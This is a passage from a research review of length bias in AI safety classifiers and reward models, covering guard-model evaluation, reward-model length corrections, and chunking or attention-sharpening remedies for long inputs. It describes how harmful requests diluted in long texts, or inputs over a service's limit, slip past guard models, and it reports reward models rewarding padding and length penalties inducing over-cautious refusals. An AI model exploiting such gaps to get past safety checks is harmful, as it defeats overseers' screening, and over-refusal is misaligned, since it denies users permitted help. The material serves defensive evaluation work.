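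The comparison sorts harmful and safe responses by length separately, so the longest fifth of each may have quite different lengths. This is fine for comparing two detectors on the same responses, but it doesn't show whether either detector can tell a harmful response from a safe one of the same length.

LLM judges raise a different worry, that a long and careful-sounding refusal might get a better safety score than a short one. Zhang and colleagues had to rule this out because their method deliberately makes refusals longer. They trained models to explain why a request is harmful, on the theory that stock refusals are easily lost in later training. They then had a judge rate responses from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). These are the results for the responses that counted as refusals:

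| Training target | Refusals | Average words | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal phrases | 315 | 17 | 1.09 |
| A chatbot's usual refusals | 331 | 26 | 1.05 |
| Explanatory refusals | 352 | 71 | 1.09 |

The explanatory refusals were four times as long as the fixed ones but got the same average score. Across all 998 refusals, which ranged from 6 to 95 words, the correlation between length and judged harm was 0.208. Longer refusals were therefore scored as slightly more harmful, whereas a judge biased towards long refusals would score them as less harmful. This is weak evidence, because the judge gave 96.3% of the refusals a score of 1, so the correlation depends on only about 37 responses that scored higher. Length also wasn't manipulated, so the longer refusals may have contained more questionable material.

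In a second test, Zhang and colleagues did control the length. They paired each harmful prompt with both a terse refusal and one padded with empty text, and the judge gave both the safest rating. The padding evidently didn't make a safe refusal look harmful. But the terse refusal already had the best possible score, so padding couldn't have improved it. The test therefore can't rule out that extra cautious wording would make a partly harmful answer look safer, which is the more worrying case. To test that, researchers would have to pad answers that score 2, 3 or 4.

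Chen and colleagues also varied length around fixed harmful passages, but their results reflect dilution as well as length.

### How to check for a length confound

Testing a classifier on a held-out part of its dataset won't reveal whether it relies on length. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm classifiers, points out that a random split puts the same shortcut in both the training and test data. It recommends testing on at least one other dataset and repeating the test with length controlled.

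An invented example shows how the main statistical checks work. A test set has 100 safe responses (80 short, 20 long) and 100 harmful ones (20 short, 80 long). Classifier A flags every long response and no short ones. Classifier B ignores length and flags 80% of the harmful responses and 20% of the safe ones in both the short and long groups. Both classifiers flag 80 harmful and 20 safe responses, so they have the same recall and false alarm rate.

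| Check | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on all responses | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUROC of length alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUROC among short responses | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AUROC among long responses | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AUROC after removing what length predicts | 0.50 | 0.70 |

These figures count a tie between a safe and a harmful response as half a success.

A *length-only baseline* uses length as the score. Here it performs as well as both classifiers, so the test set can't show whether either one does more than measure length. The match also doesn't show which classifier relies on length. Researchers should decide from the training data whether longer or shorter counts as harmful, as Kadadekar did, because choosing the better direction after seeing the test results would inflate the baseline's score. A single AUROC for length can also miss a more complicated pattern, such as harmful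 responses being mostly of medium length.

*Comparison within length bands* does separate the two classifiers. Among responses of similar length, A does no better than chance and B performs as well as before. Real bands still contain some variation in length, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes about its own five groups, so a little confounding by length can remain. The same study could not use bands on one dataset because 99.45% of one model's valid responses had hit a 256-token limit.

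The last check, called *residualisation*, subtracts the part of a score that length predicts:

$$s' = s - \hat{s}(L)$$

Here $s$ is the original score and $\hat{s}(L)$ is the expected score for a response of length $L$. If a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, classifier A averages exactly 0 on short responses and 1 on long ones. Subtracting these averages leaves 0 for every response, so the adjusted scores can't separate safe responses from harmful ones. Classifier B averages 0.32 on short responses and 0.68 on long ones, and its adjusted scores still have an AUROC of 0.70.

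In a careful version of this method, Li and colleagues use linear regression to predict the probe score from the response's word and character counts. They fit the regression on four fifths of the data and apply it to the remaining fifth, so that no response influences its own correction. A linear fit removes only a straight-line relationship, so a score that rises steeply with length and then levels off would still partly depend on length.

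Correcting for length can have a large or a negligible effect. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses a score that adds up a quantity over every token, so it grows with the length of the answer. Even so, the correction changed the AUROC for single answers by at most 0.01, except in one test for a hidden love of owls, where the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The effect was far larger in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a study of mathematics problems. Counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted whether one model's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.807, which dropped to 0.474 after the correction.

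### When length is part of the evidence

Classifier B never used length, but residualisation removed about a third of its advantage over guessing. The harmful responses were longer, so any accurate classifier would give long responses higher scores on average, and subtracting that average removes some of its accuracy. A drop after residualisation therefore does not prove that a classifier relied on length.

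In some tasks, length is a legitimate signal. The mathematics study found that output length predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.965, because models write more on harder problems. The study concludes that hedging words were a proxy for length, which may be right, but hedging and length could also both reflect difficulty. Similarly, a long response to a harmful request is often long because the model complied. An operator who only wants to catch such responses may reasonably use length as one clue, provided attackers can't easily evade it by asking for short answers.

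In Li's persona scenario on Llama, corrections for length can barely help. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.995, so hardly any safe and unsafe responses are similar in length. Each length band would contain almost entirely one label, and residualisation would remove most of what any good classifier could detect. Separating the two explanations would require different data, such as one-line answers that reveal the dangerous step and refusals that run to several paragraphs.

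## Do reward models favour long responses, and does that affect safety?

Reward models can also pick up a length confound. If longer responses score higher, a language model trained on the scores learns to write longer ones. Singhal and colleagues described this problem in 2023. In their experiments, the correlation between reward and length was 0.55, 0.67 and 0.72 on three datasets, according to Lamparth and colleagues' review of 30 studies of ways to correct reward models.

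### How the preference gets in

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that annotators are told to choose the more informative response, which usually has more words. A reward model trained on their choices can reduce its error by rewarding length itself.

The tilt in the data can be small. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which an LLM, following a rule to prefer longer responses, reproduced 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Suppose a reward model could detect only which response is longer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it would minimise its loss by giving the longer response a lead $d$ with $\sigma(d) = 0.571$:

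$$d = \ln\frac{0.571}{0.429} \approx 0.29$$

A lead of 0.29 would rarely outweigh a clear difference in quality. But a language model in training can gain that lead on every prompt just by writing more, which is easier than writing better content. This may be why another study in the review found that training greatly amplifies a slight bias towards long responses in the data.

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a correlation between reward and length doesn't prove that a reward model is biased. A better test changes the length and keeps the correctness fixed.

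### Which reward models still favour length?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for length bias using grade-school maths problems. For each problem they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded.

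| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer | Prefers padded correct answer | Correlation with length, all prompts pooled | Correlation with length, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 |

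DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, so its score of 83.7% on padded answers comes almost entirely from a preference for longer answers. With the four newer models, padding a correct answer instead lowered its chance of beating a wrong one by 8 to 25 percentage points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the padded versions, so any mistakes it introduced would also have lowered these scores.

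The correlations don't show the same overcorrection. The pooled figures come from RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, and all five are clearly positive. However, they compare responses to different prompts, so they could be positive just because some prompts attract responses that are both longer and better. The last column compares 64 responses to the same prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. These correlations are much weaker, but three of the four newer models still slightly favour length. The same reward model can therefore penalise padding in maths and mildly reward length elsewhere.

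Even in maths, the direction of the length bias depends on the type of reward model. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They lengthened steps by duplicating text or having a language model reword them, without changing the meaning or correctness, and the longer steps consistently scored higher.

### Subtracting a penalty

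The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of length:

$$r' = r - \alpha L$$

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, which lowers a response's score by one point for every 1,000 extra characters. The significance of one point depends on the reward model, because the scale is arbitrary. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between the scores of good and bad responses was 2.8 points for the AllenAI model and 10.7 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, so one point is more than a third of the AllenAI model's gap but less than a tenth of Skywork's. A penalty tuned for one model may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

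Residualisation, described earlier for safety scores, is a more flexible correction because it subtracts the average reward at each length. Huang and colleagues developed a version that fits a smooth curve, so the correction can level off for long responses. Shinoda and colleagues compared both corrections with a method of their own that edits neurons inside the reward model. These are the results for FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model:

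| Correction | RewardBench, better response is longer | RewardBench, better response is shorter | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | Length-controlled win rate after training | Average characters after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| Linear penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| Average at each length | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 43.1% | 1,929 |
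| Neuron editing | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 2,345 |

The better response has the more elaborate style in the Easy part of RM-Bench and the plainer style in the Hard part. For the last two columns, the researchers used the reward model to choose training examples for Llama-3-8B and compared the trained model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for differences in length.

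The linear penalty gained 7 points where the better response was shorter and lost less than 2 where it was longer. Subtracting the average did about as well on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench it changed the reward model's bias from favouring elaborate responses to favouring plain ones. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 71.3% both before and after, so an average score can stay the same even when the responses a reward model gets wrong change completely.

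### Why a pooled correction can backfire

Training and selection compare responses to the same prompt, but Huang's curve comes from responses to many prompts. Here is an invented example:

| Prompt | Length of response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual question | 100 words | 1 |
| Short factual question | 200 words | 1 |
| Request for an essay | 500 words | 3 |
| Request for an essay | 600 words | 3 |

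For each of the two prompts, the longer and shorter responses receive the same reward. Across all four responses, however, reward rises by about 0.47 points per 100 words. Subtracting this trend lowers the longer response's reward by about half a point more than the shorter one's, so the correction creates a preference for brevity that the reward model didn't have.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested Huang's method on the five reward models from Fein's study. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the correlation among responses to the same prompt rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, the correction lowered the average share of correct picks from 62.1% to 61.2%. For the AllenAI model, the share fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

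Huang's own results were better. The method raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models, and it improved the length-controlled win rates of four trained language models by about 7 to 9.5 points. The method can clearly help, but the pooled correlation is a poor measure of whether it has.

### Separating length inside the reward model

Other methods change the reward model itself. ODIN, a 2024 method in the review by Lamparth and colleagues, trains two output layers whose scores add up to the reward:

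$$r = r_{\text{quality}} + r_{\text{length}}$$

ODIN's training pushes the length score to correlate with response length and the quality score not to. Developers then discard the length score. In the original study, the quality score's correlation with length fell to nearly zero, and language models trained on it did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model when response lengths were equal. In a later test by Bu and colleagues, a judge preferred ODIN's responses in 28% of comparisons and the uncorrected model's in 31%. That test compared models after the same number of training steps, when ODIN's responses were shorter, so the two results don't directly conflict.

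Removing a correlation may still leave a relationship that isn't a straight line. Li and colleagues, in their study of inductive bias, therefore penalise the mutual information between length and the reward model's preference, which measures any statistical dependence between the two. Their objective is to maximise

$$I(\text{preference}; \text{prompt and responses}) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference}; \text{length})$$

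where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The method needs a second small network during training to estimate the last term.

Two methods from 2026 avoid retraining. Fein and colleagues average the final hidden states of padded answers and of concise ones, and take the difference between the averages as the direction $p$ for length. They scale $p$ to length 1 and remove it from each new hidden state before the reward model computes its score:

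$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

With this change, the AllenAI model preferred padded correct answers to wrong ones 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and its accuracy on concise answers stayed at about 81%. DeBERTa's score on padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as expected of a reward model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones without using length.

The method also weakened the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt, for all five models. When the models picked the best of 64 AlpacaEval responses, four of the corrected models beat their uncorrected versions, with length-controlled win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. The AllenAI model's picks got worse (46.2%), although its correlation had moved closer to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011. Average accuracy on maths problems rose by 0.7 points, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and the newer models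 barely changed.

Shinoda's neuron editing instead looks for neurons whose activity rises or falls with length or with one of four other features of style, such as exclamation marks. It sets these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values $m^*$, so that the comparison between two responses becomes

$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ each stand for the prompt with one of the responses. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method improves results without the trade-offs of the other corrections. But it removed very little length bias from FsfairX. Where the better response was shorter, accuracy rose by only 0.09 points and remained 17 points below the figure for pairs where it was longer. The trained model's win rate did improve, but the method edits neurons for five features at once, so this result can't show that length was responsible.

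For process reward models, Zheng and colleagues combine a length penalty with a second network that estimates the length bias. When Llama-3-70B wrote 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem, the standard reward model picked a correct one for 44.8% of the problems. The complete method raised this to 49.2% and shortened the chosen solutions by 44%. A length penalty alone shortened them by 11% and left accuracy unchanged. A version of Huang's method lowered accuracy to 39.0%. When two weaker language models wrote the solutions, the complete method raised accuracy by only 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points.

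### Removing useful detail

Correcting for length can also make a reward model worse at predicting which response people prefer. Singhal and colleagues tried length balancing, which changes the preference data so that longer responses are not preferred more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, a dataset of answers to open questions, this removed the correlation between reward and length but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

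Bu and colleagues studied prompts for which annotators preferred the longer response. Both length balancing and a two-score method like ODIN more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on these prompts. Their alternative keeps the length score but multiplies it by a weight that depends on the prompt, so length can still count when a user asks for detail. The resulting language model wrote shorter responses than the uncorrected one, yet a judge preferred it in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected model in 28%. The result comes from a single training run.

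### Can one bias replace another?

Lamparth and colleagues raise the broader objection that if developers remove the reward for length, training can push the language model towards another superficial feature instead. They call this *reward bias substitution*. It can happen because length, confidence, flattery and other superficial features are correlated with one another, and a reward model may reward several of them.

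In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They repeated each setting with four random seeds.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
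| Stated confidence in answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the heavier penalty, the model became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have seen no problem. The proposed explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes extra words and reward models already score it lower. In Fein's experiments, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered its chance of outscoring a wrong answer by 23 percentage points on average.

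The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can cause damage that standard checks miss, but weaker evidence that one bias replaced another. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers did not test whether the reward for confident wording caused either change. Training without a penalty had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, partly because the software capped them at 256. The lighter penalty returned responses to about their original length and caused no statistically clear loss of accuracy. Clear harm appeared only with the heavier penalty, which made responses shorter than before training, so an excessive penalty may be enough to explain the harm.

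The review doesn't establish how common substitution is, because none of the 30 studies measured enough other features of the trained models' responses to rule it out. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, though in two of these the loss appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Overcorrection can also reduce quality without any second bias.

### What happens to refusals?

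A refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer, so a preference for length could make a reward model favour harmful answers. Suppose the reward is $q + bL$, where $q$ measures everything except length and $b$ is the bonus per word. The refusal then scores higher only if

$$q_{\text{refusal}} - q_{\text{answer}} > b\,(L_{\text{answer}} - L_{\text{refusal}})$$

With a bonus of $b = 0.005$ per word, a 30-word refusal must score 1.85 points higher than a 400-word harmful answer on qualities other than length just to match its total score. Overcorrecting for length can make $b$ negative, which gives the shorter refusal an advantage. Short refusals of harmless requests get the same advantage, so the trained model may learn to refuse too often.

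This argument is an inference, and real reward models may behave differently. Their training data can include harmful requests for which annotators preferred a short refusal, so a reward model could learn to favour length only on other prompts. A language model could also get the length bonus by writing longer refusals. RewardBench and RM-Bench both contain safety prompts, but the accuracy figures above combine results on those prompts with results on other subjects, so the figures can't show how correcting for length affects refusals.

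The most direct results concern refusals of harmless requests, and all of them come from the review by Lamparth and colleagues. In one 2026 study, Wang and colleagues changed the weights of a reward model's training pairs to improve its results on RM-Bench. On harmless requests where the better response was also the more elaborate one, the model's accuracy fell by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced the loss to the new weights, which reduced the influence of pairs where a long, helpful response beat a short refusal. The result is strong evidence that a change to the preference data can teach a reward model to favour short refusals. The study didn't use the reward model to train a language model, so the effect on a chatbot is unknown.

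Miao and colleagues trained language models with a length penalty and noticed over-cautious refusals late in training. They gave examples but didn't compare the refusal rate with that of a model trained without the penalty. Another method, CROME, trains reward models to ignore superficial features in general. When picking the best of several responses to harmless prompts, a reward model trained with CROME chose refusals only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than one trained without it.

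Measurements therefore show that correcting for length can make models refuse too much, though the size of this effect varies greatly with the method. An uncorrected preference for length could plausibly make models comply with harmful requests, but this rests on the argument above rather than on measurement.

### Long prompts

A reward model's preference for long responses may not indicate how well it handles long prompts. The experiments above provide little evidence about long prompts. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, cut the prompts in their training run to 2,000 characters. LongRM, a project on reward models for long contexts, has its own benchmark for long prompts.

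Standard reward models, like many guard models, compute their score from the last token, so dilution could affect them too. If a user pastes in a long report with one dangerous request in the middle, the reward model might miss the request and give a harmful answer a high score. The guard model experiments make this plausible, but they didn't include reward models.

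## Which remedies for long inputs work, and what do they cost?

In tests by Chen and colleagues, guard models missed most harmful passages in the longest texts, and much of the drop in detection occurred at lengths within the models' context windows. Many guards and moderation services also limit how much text they accept, and operators often meet this simpler problem first. When an input exceeds the limit, the software can reject it, truncate it, or split it into segments.

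### What the providers document

In August 2026, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page listed a 512-token window and recommended splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel.

Model Armor, Google's screening service for prompts and responses, had limits of 10,000 tokens for its jailbreak and harmful-content filters and 130,000 for its sensitive-data filter, according to Google Cloud's documentation from the same month. When a text exceeds a filter's limit, the filter can still report a match, but if it finds none, it returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND". A program that only looks for matches would treat both results as a pass. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* date the jailbreak filter's 10,000-token limit to July 28, 2025, and call a skipped check "SKIP_DETECTION" instead.

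Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails mainly limits how much text it processes per second, measured in units of about 1,000 characters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas*, as of May 2026, listed a default of 200 units per second for one version of the content filter in two US regions and 25 elsewhere. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) advises developers to send up to 25,000 characters in one request and to split anything longer, starting with segments of 12 units. It warns that very small segments lose context and may split an important passage.

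Neither OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, as of August 2026, nor its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a maximum text length or advice on splitting long inputs.

These limits describe how much text a service accepts, not how well it finds harm in that text. Amazon's suggested segments of 12,000 characters hold about 2,000 words. The six guards that Chen and colleagues studied most closely had an average F1 of 83 at 256 words and 67 at 2,048 words. Amazon's filter wasn't among them, but segments of this size may still be long enough for dilution.

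### Cutting the text

Truncating the input takes the least compute, because the guard processes less text. How much the guard misses depends on where the evidence is. Truncating to 256 tokens hurt performance only slightly on naturally long harmful prompts, where signs of harm ran through the whole text. When the task was to check an answer against a source passage, Ronchetti found that the same limit cut off the question and answer in 61–66% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long.

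Lenin and colleagues trained their streaming guard on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, they score the first and last windows, which together cover about twice that length. In a text of 32,768 words, or about 44,000 tokens, the two windows would cover about 9%. They would also cover the positions where guards already do best, since Chen and colleagues found that guards did worst in the middle of a text.

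### Splitting and the false alarm formula

Chunking covers the whole text by splitting its $L$ words into segments of up to $W$ words, which gives $n = L/W$ segments, rounded up. The guard classifies each segment, and the software flags the whole text if any segment is flagged. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but about 20% of a 512-word segment, so chunking reverses most of the dilution.

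Splitting a long input into segments may cut a harmful passage in two. This happens to a randomly placed 100-word passage about 19% of the time with 512-word segments and 77% of the time with 128-word segments. Overlapping the segments by 100 words keeps any passage of that length whole in at least one segment, but it requires about 24% more segments when they are 512 words long and more than four times as many when they are 128 words long. A guard that classifies each segment separately can still miss harm spread over several segments.

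The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose the guard wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability $p$, and its errors on different segments are independent. It passes one segment with probability $1-p$ and all $n$ segments with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the false alarm rate for the whole text is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a false alarm rate of $p = 1\%$ per segment, a harmless text of 64 segments has a 47% chance of raising a false alarm. To keep the rate for the whole text at 1%, $p$ would have to fall to about 0.016%, or one false alarm in roughly 6,400 harmless segments.

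Segments from the same document aren't independent, because they share a subject, a style and often a vocabulary. A guard that wrongly flags one page of a toxicology textbook will probably flag others. This concentrates the false alarms in fewer documents, so the formula overstates how many documents are affected.

For example, suppose a tenth of all documents are about toxicology, the guard wrongly flags 10% of their segments, and it never flags a harmless segment elsewhere. The average $p$ is still 1%, but only about 10% of 64-segment documents get a false alarm, not 47%. Those false alarms are all on toxicology documents, and the guard would flag 99.9% of the ones that long.

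Splitting can also raise $p$ itself. A segment may contain a violent quotation but not the sentence that condemns it, so a guard may flag text that it would have passed in context.

### Measured false alarms

Chen and colleagues measured how often chunking caused false alarms on the harmless texts in their main benchmark. These are averages for six guards:

| Words in the text | Number of 512-word segments | False alarm rate | Number of 64-word segments | False alarm rate |
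|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 14.2% | 4 | 21.8% |
| 1,024 | 2 | 16.6% | 16 | 30.8% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 22.2% | 64 | 44.3% |
| 16,384 | 32 | 29.7% | 256 | 64.2% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 34.9% | 512 | 75.5% |

If every 512-word segment had a 14.2% chance of a false alarm, the formula would give a rate of almost 100% for 64 segments. The measured rate is only 34.9%, mainly because the segments differ. Each text contains one harmless passage from a safety dataset, which may well look risky, and the rest is Wikipedia text. If the segment with the passage keeps its 14.2% chance, a rate of only about 0.4% for each of the other 63 segments would produce the measured result.

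The same calculation gives 2.8% for the extra segment in a 1,024-word text. The rate per segment therefore seems to fall as segments are added, which would happen if false alarms were concentrated in certain texts or certain guards. The Wikipedia text had passed a filter made of guard models, so chunking would probably cause more false alarms on ordinary documents.

The extra false alarms barely affect F1. At 32,768 words, 64-word segments caused more than twice as many false alarms as 512-word segments, but average F1 was 76.1, compared with 77.5 for the larger segments, because the smaller segments also caught more harmful texts. The figures imply a recall of very roughly 95% for the smaller segments, compared with 79% for the larger ones.

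That trade-off looks even because 58% of the benchmark is harmful. If only 100 of 10,000 long inputs were harmful, the smaller segments would catch about 16 more harmful inputs and raise about 4,000 more false alarms. An operator whose traffic is mostly harmless should therefore prefer larger segments than it would choose based on F1.

### Sharpening selected attention heads

The second remedy from Chen and colleagues leaves the text whole and changes the guard. A few attention heads still favour the harmful passage in a long text, but the filler outweighs it. Sharpening divides these heads' scores by a number $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax:

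$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Setting $\tau = 0.5$ doubles every gap between two scores. In the earlier invented example with 32,000 filler tokens, doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raises the harmful passage's share of the attention from 1.1% to 7.9%. This doesn't require locating the passage, because sharpening widens whatever score gaps the head already produces.

Chen and colleagues tried sharpening 1%, 5% or 10% of the heads at four values of $\tau$. For most lengths, the best setting was 10% of heads with $\tau = 0.5$. Stronger sharpening was worse, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the average F1 on 256-word texts fell below that of the unchanged guards. On the longest texts, the best setting raised F1 from 40 to 56, while chunking reached 78.

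### Settings chosen by length

No setting was best at every length. At 256 words, for instance, the guards did slightly better without chunking. Chen and colleagues therefore built a table for each guard listing the setting with the best F1 at each length, separately for prompts and responses. They chose the settings on 70% of the benchmark's passages and tested them on the rest.

In use, the guard first classifies the whole text. If it labels the text unsafe, that verdict stands. Otherwise, the software looks up the setting for that length in a table and runs the guard again with chunking or sharpening, unless the setting is to use neither.

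The researchers tested this procedure on five sets of long inputs. They measured F1 on the three sets that contain both harmful and harmless texts, and recall on the two that contain only attacks. The table shows each guard's average score over the five sets.

| Guard model | Original score | Gain from chunking, in points | Gain from sharpening, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, version 2 | 39.1 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
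| Nemotron, version 3 | 42.7 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.9 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.4 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| PolyGuard | 82.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 87.2 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| Average | 61.8 | +21.8 | +12.6 |

Chunking brought all six guards to scores between 79 and 89, so it mostly helped the weaker ones. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard gained almost nothing because they already did well on most of these inputs. Both may still need a remedy for the longest texts, since Qwen3Guard's recall on the main benchmark halved between 16,384 and 32,768 words.

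Most of YuFeng-XGuard's gain came from the many-shot jailbreak set, where most of its outputs had been unreadable. Its recall there rose from 11% to 100%, which accounts for 17.9 of the 22.7 points, so chunking apparently fixed its output format more than it improved its classification. All six guards reached 100% on this set, which is easy for chunking because many segments contain harmful material and there are no harmless prompts to flag by mistake.

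The improvement also held for other kinds of filler. Chunking raised average F1 from 47 to 71 with chatbot conversations as filler, from 57 to 74 with Chinese text and from 68 to 80 with computer code. Sharpening also helped in all three, by 9 to 12 points. Researchers assembled all of these inputs artificially, so the gains on naturally long documents are unknown.

A simpler version would do almost as well. Using one fixed segment length for every guard and input gave 20.4 of the 21.8 points. Leaving out the first pass over the whole text lowered the average by only 0.1 points.

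### What the remedies cost

On the main benchmark, chunking lowered safe recall, the share of harmless texts that the guards classified as safe, from 83.1% to 70.6%. Sharpening lowered it to 78.1%.

On the two sets of long responses, sharpening seemed to raise safe recall, from 74% to 80% and from 75% to 84%. But the procedure keeps every "unsafe" verdict from the first pass, so it can't correct false alarms. The improvement presumably came from outputs that were unreadable on the first pass, which the study counts as errors. If chunking also repaired some unreadable outputs on the main benchmark, the 12.5-point loss understates the new false alarms it caused.

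The extra processing grew with input length. The chunking procedure processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single ordinary pass at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768 words. Sharpening needed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many.

Chunking processes more tokens partly because every segment needs its own copy of the guard's instructions. If the instructions take 200 tokens and a segment holds 170 tokens of text, instructions make up more than half of the second pass. Larger segments reduce this overhead. The delay need not triple, because the guard can process segments in parallel, as Meta recommends.

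Chunking works with any guard, including a hosted service, because it changes only the input. Sharpening requires access to the guard's attention heads, which limits it to models with open weights.

The table compares these options with the activation probes described earlier, which score short windows of a text.

| Option | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse inputs over the limit | all harm in those inputs | diluted harm in inputs below the limit | blocks every harmless long text |
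| Keep the beginning | harm near the start or throughout | anything after the cut | less processing than the full text |
| Keep the beginning and the end | harm near either end or throughout | anything in between | two windows of processing |
| Split into segments | short harmful passages anywhere | harm spread over segments, some passages cut by a boundary | up to 2.9 times the tokens, many more false alarms |
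| Split with overlap | the same, plus short passages at boundaries | harm spread over segments | more segments, so more processing and probably more false alarms |
| Sharpen attention heads | some diluted passages | more than chunking does, and text beyond the window | up to 1.8 times the tokens, some more false alarms, open weights only |
| Probe with short windows | short harmful passages anywhere | many attacks spread over several messages | little processing, but needs the model's activations |

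### When there is no readable verdict

A check can also end without a verdict because the guard's output is garbled, the service skips the text or the request fails. The operator then has to choose whether to block the input or let it through.

Existing products differ in what they do when a safety check fails. The AISIX gateway blocks a request by default if Amazon's service fails or takes too long, according to its documentation page *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*. Google's Vertex AI platform can skip the check and continue when Model Armor is unavailable, according to Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*. A normal response there doesn't prove that any screening took place, so Promptfoo recommends recording skipped checks separately from clean ones. OpenAI's service can return an error instead of scores, which the application then has to handle.

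A check may also cover only part of a text. Amazon's service reports both the number of characters it checked and the total (AWS, *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*, 2026), so a program can compare the two before it accepts a "safe" result.

WildGuard gives many unreadable outputs on the longest texts, and both letting those texts through and blocking them can work poorly. A filter that let them through would stop almost no harmful long texts. If one long input in 100 were harmful, a filter that blocked them would stop at least 60 harmless texts for every harmful one.

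When a guard gives no readable verdict, splitting the text and trying again makes more sense than immediately choosing whether to block or allow it. Long inputs cause many of these failures, and YuFeng-XGuard's results suggest that a guard can often give a readable verdict on shorter segments. If there is still no verdict, AWS suggests a human reviewer or an LLM judge as a fallback. Blocking is the safer default where a single miss could do serious damage, provided the software tells the user that the check failed instead of reporting the text as harmful.

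## Do current benchmarks cover these inputs, and how should they be tested?

Most results on long inputs come from purpose-built benchmarks such as SafetyNIAH. An operator choosing a guard model is more likely to consult a general comparison, and at least four appeared in 2025 and 2026.

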